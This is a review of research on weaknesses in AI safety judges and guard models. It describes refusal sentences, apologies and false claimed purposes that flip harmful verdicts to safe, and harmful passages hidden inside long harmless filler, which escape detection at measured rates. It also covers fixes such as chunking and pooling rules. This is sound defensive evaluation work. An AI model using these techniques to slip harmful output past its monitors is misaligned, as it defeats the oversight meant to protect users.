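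The evidence on tone is weaker. Adding the ethical reflection changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts more often than rerunning the model did, but the changes went both ways, with 14 new misses and 5 corrected ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, before correcting for the nine additions tested. The reflection also raised the judge's disagreement with itself from 0.5 to 3.3 percent. It clearly affected the verdicts, but it may not have made the judge more lenient. Zhou and colleagues call the individual tone effects suggestive.

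The additions barely changed the verdicts of most other judges. No addition changed more than 1.2 percent of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model from OpenAI, which is below its noise floor. Unlike Llama Guard 4, it reasons before it answers, which might explain the difference, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that. DeepSeek's noise floor was 4.8 percent, higher than any effect measured on it, so its results are inconclusive. The general-purpose judges were all small or mid-sized models, and today's strongest models may behave differently.

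Two annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other 10, the reply did contain harmful material, although the benchmark had labelled it a refusal. One annotator was an author of the paper, and the other labelled only part of the sample.

### What a stricter grading instruction changes

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the grading instruction, GPT-4o-mini's error rate under the claimed refusal fell from 19.9 to 1.7 percent. The original instruction already included a warning that a reply can begin by refusing and still be unsafe. The replacement was shorter and told the model to look only for specific, usable harmful content, ignoring tone, disclaimers and framing. The model and the replies stayed the same, so the new wording must have caused the improvement.

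It is less clear that the judge became better at separating content from presentation. The stricter instruction might simply make it flag more, so that harmful replies score further above the threshold and an added sentence is less likely to push them below it. Zhou and colleagues' rates exclude replies that a judge had misjudged from the start, so they do not show whether the new instruction caused more false alarms. Adding a lecture to a refusal produced false alarms on 2.3 percent of refusals with the stricter instruction and 0.4 percent with the original one, which weakly suggests that the stricter instruction made the judge quicker to flag.

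Small changes in the wording of a judge's instructions can change how strict it is. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of an instruction with the same definition of harm and gave each to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the version, the judge labelled between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful. Among versions that differed only in phrasing, the figure varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate.

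### Does a claim count as formatting?

Bullet points change a reply's layout and a lecture changes its tone, but a stated refusal to help makes a claim that the judge has to compare with the rest of the reply. If harmful instructions follow, the refusal is a spurious cue, since it doesn't remove them. The judge still shouldn't ignore it as it would ignore a bullet point, because when nothing harmful follows, the refusal is what makes the reply safe.

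It is harder to say whether a claimed purpose should change the verdict, because an operator may reasonably allow material for a training course that it would not allow elsewhere. However, the claim in Zhou and colleagues' test was false, and it appeared in the reply being judged. A judge that accepts such a claim is relying on the text it is supposed to check, where a model could write anything.

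Tone and claims are also hard to separate. Zhou and colleagues class the closing warning as tone, but it describes the material as dangerous. With that warning added, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 of the 23 harmful replies it had missed. Likewise, the apology in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests includes a statement that the model cannot respond, so their largest figures measure more than politeness.

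*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of safety judges on Chinese text, found that some relied on the task's apparent format or the user's apparent intent instead of the reply's content. These judges may treat a translation or formatting exercise as low-risk even when the result is harmful.

### How guard models learn that refusals are safe

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced the effect of refusals to training data. Developers often collect safe replies from models that refuse harmful prompts, and harmful replies from models without safety training. The researchers counted the resulting labels in two datasets, looking only at replies to harmful prompts:

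| Reply | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

In GR-Train, 87 percent of the harmless replies are refusals, compared with 0.55 percent of the harmful ones. A refusal therefore divides the odds of harm by about 158, lowering the log-odds by 5.1. If a guard had fully learned this association and combined it with its other evidence, adding a refusal to a reply with a 95 percent chance of being harmful would lower that chance to about 11 percent. WildGuardMix contains no harmful replies that include a refusal, so a guard can't learn from it that such replies exist.

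Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar pattern in RewardBench2, a benchmark for models that score replies. In its safety section, replies with an apologetic refusal had up to 161 times the odds of being the preferred one. They did not test whether any model relied on this pattern.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models from six families. They inserted each of three refusal sentences into harmful replies and counted a failure if at least one of them changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless". They also inserted three control sentences that were not refusals, which show how often adding any sentence changes the verdict, including through random noise. Zhou and colleagues had no comparable neutral addition.

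These are the failure rates when the sentence came at the start of the reply, as shares of the harmful replies in WildGuard's test set:

| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
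| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 67.4 percent of the unaltered harmful replies, so a refusal sentence could undo more than half of its correct detections. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, and the two GuardReasoner models on GR-Train. Refusal sentences had large effects on all three, well above those of control sentences. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data to which NVIDIA had added 5,200 varied safe replies, such as explanations of a risk or offers of other help, and refusals affected them hardly more than control sentences did. This pattern is consistent with training data being the cause, but the guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove it.

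For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models, the refusals raised the failure rate by only about 2 percentage points more than the controls did, a difference of roughly six replies. Refusals sometimes had a stronger effect elsewhere in the reply. On a second test set, a refusal at the end caused Llama Guard 3 8B to fail on 23.9 percent of harmful replies. But the researchers tested the controls only at the start, so it is unknown how much of that figure is specific to refusals.

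Feng and colleagues also split two of the refusal sentences into parts and tried each part on WildGuard. A fragment without a refusal caused no failures. An apology alone caused failures on 7.1 percent of harmful replies, a full refusal without an apology on 21.4 percent, and the two together on 37.7 percent. The refusal had a larger effect than the apology, but the apology had some effect by itself.

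Some of these guards also separately label whether a reply is a refusal. When a refusal sentence made them miss harm, WildGuard changed that label in 62 percent of cases and Qwen3Guard 8B in only 19 percent. The guards therefore often treated a reply as harmless without classifying it as a refusal.

### Suppressing the components that carry the cue

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the cue from seven of the guards without changing the models' weights. They left out the two Nemotron guards, which had too little of the problem. A guard model contains many attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process it at each token. The method attaches an on-off switch to each head and neuron and learns which ones to turn off.

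Training works with two versions of the guard at once. One uses only the components to be kept, and the other uses only those to be removed. The researchers minimised:

loss = 10 × L(kept) + 1 × L(removed) + 10 × size of the removed part

L(kept) is low when the kept part reproduces the guard's normal verdicts. L(removed) is low when the removed part reproduces the guard's mistaken verdicts on replies with a refusal sentence. The last term discourages switching off more components than necessary. For most guards, the training used 300 examples of the mistake and 150 ordinary replies, half of which were refusals. Afterwards, the researchers permanently disabled the removed components, so the repaired guard needs no extra computation.

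Disabling 0.7 to 8.6 percent of the components cut the average failure rate by 79 percent, from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7 to 2.9 percent, but GuardReasoner 1B's fell only from 21.7 to 11.7 percent. The new average is close to the 4.2 percent that control sentences caused in the same guards before the repair. Reductions were similar on two other test sets. They also mostly carried over to refusals in the middle or at the end of a reply, although the training examples had refusals only at the start.

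The repair also made several guards stricter. Average recall on unaltered harmful replies rose from 71.6 to 76.7 percent, while F1 stayed about the same. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the published scores imply that the false positive rate rose from about 6 to 12 percent, so some of its improvement may come from a lower threshold for flagging replies. WildGuard's false positive rate rose only from about 2 to 3 percent, too little to explain why its failures nearly disappeared.

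The guards could still recognise genuine refusals, with average recall falling from 98.9 to 96.9 percent among the five that report them. In WildGuard, when the method could switch off only neurons, refusal sentences at the start of a reply no longer caused failures, but F1 on ordinary replies fell from 75.9 to 41.6 percent. With only attention heads switched off, F1 held up but the failure rate stayed at 16 percent.

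Feng and colleagues tested the repaired guards with the same three refusal sentences they had used to choose the components. They had shown that other wordings also mislead the original guards, but they did not report whether the repair protects against those. Training a guard to give the same verdict across many formats and phrasings could also help, but it is similarly unclear whether this would protect against variations missing from the training data.

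## How much detection is lost when harmful text sits inside long harmless text?

People give language models whole reports, e-mail threads and codebases. A harmful passage in such an input may make up less than one percent of what a safety classifier reads. Developers rarely test classifiers on inputs like these. Chen and colleagues gathered 17 benchmarks for guard models, and the average prompt or reply was no longer than 272 words in any of them.

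### Guard models on inputs of up to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues built longer inputs by placing labelled passages from those benchmarks inside text from English Wikipedia. They used eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep harmful text out of the filler, they ran a set of guard models on every piece, both as a prompt and as a reply, and discarded any piece that any guard flagged. The correct verdict on a long input is therefore the same as on the passage alone. At each length, the guards classified 2,200 inputs with a harmful passage and 1,600 with a harmless one.

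The results fill 15 rows but cover 13 guard models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard appear in both strict and loose mode. The table shows the guards with the smallest and largest losses, and three in between:

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | False positives, 256 words | False positives, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
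| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.0% | 77.5% | 70.1% | 50.1% | 32.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Average of all 15 rows | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 13.3% | 12.0% |

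Average unsafe recall fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest inputs, and every row in the paper's table lost at least 14 points. The table's average false positive rate fell by 1.3 points, although the paper's text reports slightly worse verdicts on harmless inputs. More than half of the loss in recall occurred by 4,096 words, the length of a magazine article, so the problem isn't confined to extreme inputs.

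WildGuard's last two figures should be read with care because Chen and colleagues counted any answer that did not follow the expected format as wrong. An unreadable answer therefore counted as a false alarm if the input was harmless and as a miss if it was harmful. At 32,768 words, 1,509 of WildGuard's 3,800 answers were unreadable, which explains why it seemed to raise so many false alarms. It also flagged only 2 of the 2,200 harmful inputs. Even if every unreadable answer had been about a harmful input, WildGuard would still have called 689 harmful inputs safe in the correct format. Only four guards gave unreadable answers more than 1 percent of the time at this length, and they are the only ones whose false positive rates rose.

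The most robust guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, was one of those four, so its real loss may be smaller than 15 points. It is larger than the others and reasons before it answers. Reasoning alone can't explain its robustness, because GuardReasoner 8B and Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B also reason but lost 44 and 63 points.

Results from Qwen3Guard's two modes, which share the same weights, suggest that lowering a guard's threshold would recover only part of the detection lost on long inputs. In strict mode at 32,768 words, one version flagged 33.5 percent of harmful inputs and 4.8 percent of harmless ones. In loose mode at 256 words, it flagged 56.5 percent of harmful inputs and 3.6 percent of harmless ones. It caught far fewer harmful inputs at the longer length despite a slightly higher false positive rate, so it had become worse at distinguishing harmful inputs from harmless ones, not just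 more lenient.

Recall was also higher when the passage came at the very start or end of the prompt than when it came in between, by 7 points in 256-word prompts and 31 points in 16,384-word prompts. Filler on the same topic as the passage lowered recall by 2 to 4 points less than random filler did. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the topic.

They also replaced the Wikipedia text with three other kinds of filler and tested six of the guards again:

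| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 68.7% | 27.3% | −41.3 points |
| Program code | 83.7% | 49.0% | −34.7 points |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | −33.0 points |

With English Wikipedia as filler, the same six guards had lost about 50 points on a larger set of passages. Each figure in the table comes from only about 50 harmful inputs, so the differences between fillers are imprecise. But the loss was large with every filler, so it is not specific to English encyclopedia articles.

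### Dilution, length or a learned cue?

A guard could miss the passage because it makes up too little of the input, because the guard handles any long input badly, or because its training data taught it that long texts are safe. Chen and colleagues' test with repeated passages, which lengthens an input without diluting the harm, helps to separate these causes. The table shows average unsafe recall for the 13 guards, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode:

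| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Harmful passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

At 32,768 words, the guards caught the repeated passages 42 points more often than the diluted ones, although the inputs were equally long. If the effects add up, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points and length for the other 18. The 9-point gap at 256 words is probably also due to dilution, since many of those inputs already contained filler.

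A learned rule that long text is safe should lower the scores of both repeated and diluted passages. Such a rule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the control can't exclude it completely. Repeating a passage may raise its score so far above the threshold that a length penalty changes few verdicts, while the same penalty could push many diluted passages below it. However, in the six guards that Chen and colleagues examined more closely, the scores of repeated passages did not fall systematically as the inputs grew, which is more direct evidence against a strong length rule, at least in those six.

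The remaining 18 points may have little to do with learned cues. Some of the longest inputs were probably too long for the models. Qwen3Guard is fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, which has a native window of 32,768 tokens (*Davinci-Tool*, 2026), and 32,768 words of English exceed that. With filler, the strict mode's recall dropped most steeply in the last doubling of length, from 62.8 to 33.5 percent. Guards also learn mostly from short texts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) puts the usual window of a guard model at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Unreadable answers may account for some of the rest.

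The filler could also lower the score directly, even if the harmful passage remained easy to find, because guards may have learned to associate harmless informative text with a safe label. The best evidence for this comes from She, Peterson and colleagues (2025). In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, they studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. They gave five guards 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages.

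Adding the passages changed 10.9 percent of verdicts on average, and 72 percent of those changes were from right to wrong. The average miss rate rose by 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 changed 24 percent of its verdicts, about nine in ten of them from right to wrong, which works out to about 19 points more on its miss rate. In Chen and colleagues' test, the same model's recall fell by 30 points between 256 and 1,024 words.

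For most of the guards, a single passage caused nearly all the lost detection, and increasing the number to ten changed few further verdicts. If dilution were the only cause, ten passages should have been much worse than one. The passages also made the guards less likely to flag harmless questions that often cause false alarms. Across 1,569 such questions, two thirds of the changed verdicts were corrections. She and colleagues suggest that the guards associate informative text with safety, or that they default to "safe" when an input becomes complicated.

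The two studies are compatible. She and colleagues added at most ten passages, while the longest inputs in the other study contained tens of thousands of words. Average recall in that study kept falling over the whole range. A guard can become less likely to flag an input as soon as some harmless text is added, and then miss the harmful passage more often as the text grows. Llama Guard 4 may show both effects, since the share of its changes that were for the worse rose from 55 percent with one passage to 95 percent with ten.

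She et al. rewrote the instructions to say that the input might contain retrieved documents and that the guard should ignore them, but this did not solve the problem. Three of the five guards changed fewer verdicts on the questions, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced the rate at which its verdicts changed by only about half a percentage point.

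### Why a short passage loses attention

Guard models are transformers, networks in which each token collects information from other tokens through a process called attention. An attention head gives every token a score e, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The head then uses these weights to average the information from all the tokens. Because the weights have a fixed total, each added token reduces the weight on the others.

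Suppose that 20 tokens reveal the harm and that each has an attention score 3 points higher than a filler token's. Each then gets about 20.1 (e³) times the weight of a filler token, so together they weigh as much as 402 filler tokens. If the text contains 200 filler tokens, the 20 tokens receive 402/(402 + 200) = 67 percent of the attention.

| Filler tokens | Attention on the 20 relevant tokens |
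|---|---|
| 200 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 2% |

The head still gives each harmful token 20 times as much attention as a filler token. The harmful tokens' total share falls because there is more filler, not because the head has learned a length cue or fails to distinguish harmful tokens from harmless ones. To keep 67 percent of the attention on the harmful tokens when the filler grows a hundredfold, their lead in attention score would have to rise by ln(100) ≈ 4.6, from 3 to 7.6.

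Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in standard transformers. Let δ be the largest possible gap between two scores in a head. With the usual settings, no token can then receive more than

exp(δ) / n

of the attention among n tokens. Because a transformer has a finite vocabulary, its scores have fixed limits, so δ is finite and every weight must approach zero as n grows.

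The theorem does not give the input length at which this matters, which depends heavily on δ. Veličković and colleagues gave a small language model, Gemma 2B, a program of about 4,000 tokens and measured δ, the gap between the highest and lowest score, in each head. It ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, with an average of 5.7. If 20 relevant tokens in a 32,000-token input had the highest possible score and all the others had the lowest, the relevant tokens would receive about 16 percent of the attention with a gap of 5.7 and more than 99.9 percent with a gap of 14.8. An average head would therefore lose most of its focus, but a few heads with very large gaps could stay focused.

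Less attention to the harmful passage doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong verdict either. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can learn to discard what it collects from irrelevant tokens. The relevant signal that remains is weaker, but transformers rescale signals between layers, which can restore its strength. Filler could hide a harmful passage by drawing attention away from it, but only measurements on real guards can show whether it does.

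### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guards at the last token of the input, where the guard forms its verdict, and averaged it over all heads and layers. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention on the filler rose. The inputs had become 128 times as long, so the passage still received far more attention than its share of the text would suggest. When the passage was repeated to fill the input, it received more attention at the greatest length than at the shortest.

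The researchers then compared the guard's scores for its two possible answers:

margin = score of "unsafe" − score of "safe"

A positive margin means the guard flags the input. Filler lowered the average margin on harmful inputs in all six guards, and in several of them many margins dropped below zero. With repeated passages, most margins stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Attention, margin and recall also varied together across the 48 combinations of guard and length. After adjusting for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. The correlation between margin and recall is largely expected, because the margin determines the verdict. The correlation between attention and margin is more informative, but it comes from six guards measured at eight lengths each, so it is weaker evidence than 48 independent observations would be. Chen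 and colleagues say that these correlations do not establish cause.

The researchers also tested more directly whether filler causes the guards to miss harmful passages. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, the guards caught 47.8 percent of the passages. When the researchers hid the filler, recall rose to 70.2 percent. When they hid the passage instead and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards still flagged 24.0 percent of the inputs. All of that filler had passed the earlier screening, so hiding text probably causes some flags by itself. This effect may also explain part of the gain from hiding the filler, but the guards' flag rate was 46 points higher when they saw only the passage than when they saw only filler, which shows that they can use the passage when nothing competes with it.

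Five percent of the attention heads supplied between 28 and 52 percent of all attention to the harmful passage, depending on the guard. Most of these heads already had this role in the general-purpose models that developers turned into the guards, and safety training strengthened it. In a second intervention, the researchers selected the 5 percent of heads that most consistently gave more attention to the passage than to the filler, and multiplied their attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall by at most 0.3 points.

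These heads therefore affect the verdict. But even an eightfold boost recovered only a small part of the guards' lost detection, so reduced attention in the selected heads cannot fully explain the loss. Other heads may also matter, and the harmless text may itself count as evidence of safety.

### Splitting the input or sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies that need no further training. One of them, chunked detection, splits the input into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and flags the whole input if the guard flags any segment. The guard then processes a harmful passage with only the filler in the same segment. This works with any guard, including one that an operator can access only through a company's interface.

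The other remedy makes the selected heads focus more on high-scoring tokens. It divides their scores by a number below 1, called a temperature, before applying softmax. In the worked example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles each relevant token's lead from 3 to 6. With 20,000 filler tokens, this raises the relevant tokens' share of attention from 2 percent to 29 percent. The operator doesn't need to know where the harmful passage is, but does need access to the guard's internal computations. The method can backfire if a filler token has the highest score, because that token then gains the most attention.

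In both cases, the operator first runs the guard in the ordinary way and accepts any "unsafe" verdict. If the verdict is "safe", a table chosen in advance gives the segment size or temperature for an input of that length. The researchers tested the remedies on new samples from their own benchmark, two collections of long jailbreak prompts and two of long replies. The table shows the average over these five tests, using F1 where a test includes harmless inputs and unsafe recall where it does not:

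| Guard model | Without a remedy | Gain from splitting | Gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V3 | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| PolyGuard | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Average | 61.8 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

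The two guards that did best without a remedy gained almost nothing. YuFeng-XGuard's gain from splitting came mostly from one of the jailbreak collections, where 88 percent of its original answers were unreadable. Splitting raised its recall there from 11 to 100 percent, but its average gain on the other four tests was 6 points.

Most of the benefit came from splitting the text. Using a fixed segment size for each guard raised the average from 61.8 to 82.2, and choosing the size by length and type of text added only another 1.4 points.

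Splitting caused more false alarms. On the researchers' own benchmark, it raised the average false positive rate from 16.9 to 29.4 percent, partly because each extra segment is another chance to flag harmless text. Sharpening raised the rate to 21.9 percent on that benchmark but lowered it on the two collections of long replies.

F1 makes the increase in false alarms look small because more than half of the benchmark's inputs are harmful. The published scores imply that splitting raised unsafe recall from about 55 to 85 percent. In a product where 3.56 percent of inputs are harmful, splitting would catch roughly 100 more harmful inputs in every 10,000 inputs and raise about 1,200 more false alarms.

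Both methods require more computation. Splitting raised the number of tokens processed to 1.4 times the original at 256 words and 2.9 times at 32,768 words. Sharpening raised it to 1.5 and 1.8 times at the same lengths.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard that always splits long inputs into overlapping segments, so that a boundary is less likely to cut a harmful passage in two. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find a document among very many others to the same spreading of attention, and tests multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents. This fits the arithmetic, which requires the lead of the relevant tokens to grow with the logarithm of the amount of filler. Neither remedy would help much if the harm emerged only when several distant parts of a text were read together.

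### Finding harmful sentences in a longer list

Dilution also affects general-purpose models not trained as guards. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia discussions into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, then asked each model for the numbers of the harmful sentences. They ran each setting 128 times with different sentences.

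When the models judged one sentence at a time, they missed few harmful sentences but flagged far too many harmless ones. In the hate speech dataset, Llama 3 caught 89 percent of the hate speech but labelled 71 percent of all sentences as hate speech, when only 38 percent were.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested models on lists of sentences. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences, recall fell as the lists grew. Another experiment varied the dilution without changing the length. Recall rose as the share of harmful sentences increased from 5 to 50 percent. The same patterns appeared in lists of up to 30,000 tokens for the two models that could read them.

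Precision also fell as the researchers added harmless sentences. This is weaker evidence, because precision falls when harmful sentences become rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same.

The share of sentences that the models flagged stayed close to the true share of harmful ones, but they often flagged the wrong sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model given a long list can roughly estimate how many sentences are harmful but cannot examine each one closely enough. An operator who monitored only the overall flag rate would not notice this failure.

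The models found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of a list and usually least reliably at the end. In Chen and colleagues' tests, at most lengths, prompts were easier when the passage was at the end than when it was in the middle. The tasks differ too much to say why the results differ. A guard gives one verdict on a whole prompt, while these models had to identify every harmful sentence by number in a list of unrelated sentences.

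### Long inputs that are harmful throughout

Planting a harmful passage in harmless text is a good way to measure dilution, but many long harmful prompts aren't structured that way. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied prompts from a safety dataset that were already long. In those over 1,000 tokens, the first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally useful for recognising harm.

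The detector that Ronchetti tested failed on long prompts. It has no training of its own and compares a language model's activations at the last token of a prompt with those from 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. For prompts of up to 256 tokens, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 74 percent of the time. For prompts over 1,000 tokens, this fell to 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. These figures don't depend on a threshold, so the detector had lost most of its ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

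Much of the loss occurred because the detector's examples were all short, and activations at the last token shift as a prompt gets longer. When Ronchetti compared long prompts with longer examples, the figure rose from 55 to 72 percent, almost as high as for short prompts. The prompts had not changed, so dilution cannot have caused that part of the loss. Splitting the input would address dilution, which was not this detector's main problem, although it would also make the pieces closer in length to the examples.

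Some naturally occurring prompts are more like the planted passages. An error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) describes harmful requests that its guard missed inside elaborate fictional stories, and attributes the misses to the stories' length and sophistication. Nobody has yet measured how common the two kinds of prompt are in ordinary use, so the 50-point loss in *LongGuard* applies to hidden passages, not to the harm a guard misses in a typical product. Other work from 2026, including *Overflip*, also finds that small guard models give unstable verdicts on lengthened inputs.

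### A detector that random padding did not weaken

Surrounding an attack with harmless text does not always make it harder to detect. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, built a detector for assistants that read a user's e-mail and can act on it. Recall did not fall when they added randomly chosen harmless e-mails to attacks, and padding with the e-mails that the detector rated least risky had only a modest effect. Recall did drop when they used knowledge of how the detector works to choose harmless words.

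The detector combines simple classifiers based on word counts with explicit rules, such as whether the e-mail contains an instruction to override earlier ones, instead of asking a language model for one verdict on the whole text. It also checks whether the e-mail requests an action that the user did not ask for. A rule that looks for a certain kind of instruction anywhere in a text produces the same output however much harmless text surrounds it. That probably explains part of the result, but Hashmi and colleagues did not test which components made the detector resistant, and they report no recall figures for random padding.

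A detector that resists padding can still be inaccurate. With its threshold set to avoid false alarms, this one had an average F1 of only 0.406 across five benchmarks and caught 2.3 percent of the attacks in a collection from NVIDIA.

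## Can a detector combine evidence so that harmless filler does not hide harm?

Activation probes and some guard models score a text token by token, then use a pooling rule to combine the scores into one. The tokens of a harmful passage can keep their high scores however much harmless text surrounds them, and the filler dilutes those scores only at the pooling step. A different pooling rule can therefore prevent dilution, but the rules that resist it best also tend to raise the most false alarms.

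### Five pooling rules

Suppose a probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens a score of +4 and each filler token a score of −2, and flags any input whose pooled score is above 0. The simplest rule takes the mean of the token scores, s₁ to sₙ. The harmful tokens add up to +80, so 40 filler tokens are enough to bring the mean down to zero. Another rule uses only the highest score:

maximum = highest of s₁, …, sₙ

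The maximum token score stays at +4 however much filler is added, but one harmless token with a mistakenly high score is enough to flag the whole input.

Attention pooling is a weighted mean. The probe computes a second number a for each token, which determines how much that token's score counts:

attention = (exp(a₁) × s₁ + … + exp(aₙ) × sₙ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

If a is 3 higher for each harmful token than for a filler token, as in the earlier example of an attention head, it takes about 800 filler tokens to bring the pooled score to zero, instead of 40. Attention pooling therefore delays dilution but does not prevent it. For 20 harmful tokens to receive half the weight among a million tokens, a would have to be about 11 higher for them than for filler.

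The last two rules smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens and then take the maximum. A moving average m gives recent tokens the most weight, and a rolling window r averages each run of w consecutive tokens:

mₜ = α × sₜ + (1 − α) × mₜ₋₁, pooled score = highest mₜ

rₜ = (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w, pooled score = highest rₜ

| Filler tokens | Mean | Attention | Maximum, moving average or rolling window |
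|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 40 | 0.0 | +3.5 | +4.0 |
| 400 | −1.7 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| 4,000 | −2.0 | −1.5 | +4.0 |

The two smoothing rules differ in how many high scores they need to raise a flag. With α = 0.5, the newest token supplies half of the moving average, so one token at +4 after a stretch of filler raises the average from −2 to +1 and triggers a flag. A 10-token window with three such tokens averages −0.2 and is not flagged, while one with four averages +0.4 and is. The window is less likely to raise a false alarm over one stray token, but it can miss a very short harmful passage.

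*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that scores a reply at every token. It argues that window averages, and rules that need a long run of high scores, can miss a harmful reply of only a few words. Few test sets contain many replies like that, so overall scores hardly reveal the problem. The guard flags a reply if one token scores above a high threshold or two tokens in a row score above a lower one.

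### Probes on inputs of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues compared these pooling rules in probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long. For each design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. They set the threshold on the same validation data, which also contained no long inputs.

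The long test inputs combined requests with entire public codebases and were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The researchers put the malicious requests at the start, at the end or just before the last codebase. The published percentages correspond to 231 attacks and 812 harmless inputs.

| Pooling in the probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
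|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, trained with attention pooling | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted mean for each window of 10 tokens, then takes the highest. It missed 7 of the 231 long attacks, while the mean probe missed 229 and the attention probe missed 203.

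In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless inputs and missed most of the attacks, which is what dilution would cause. These results contradict their statement that attention pooling flags too much on long inputs. A lower threshold for long inputs might have caught some of those attacks, but the researchers did not report testing one.

The maximum-based probes, by contrast, missed at most one long attack but flagged between 8 and 82 percent of the long harmless inputs. Many of these probes have several heads, each with its own way of scoring tokens, and add up the highest score from each head. More heads mean more chances for stray high scores, which may explain why the version with 20 heads did worst. Results for these probes also varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

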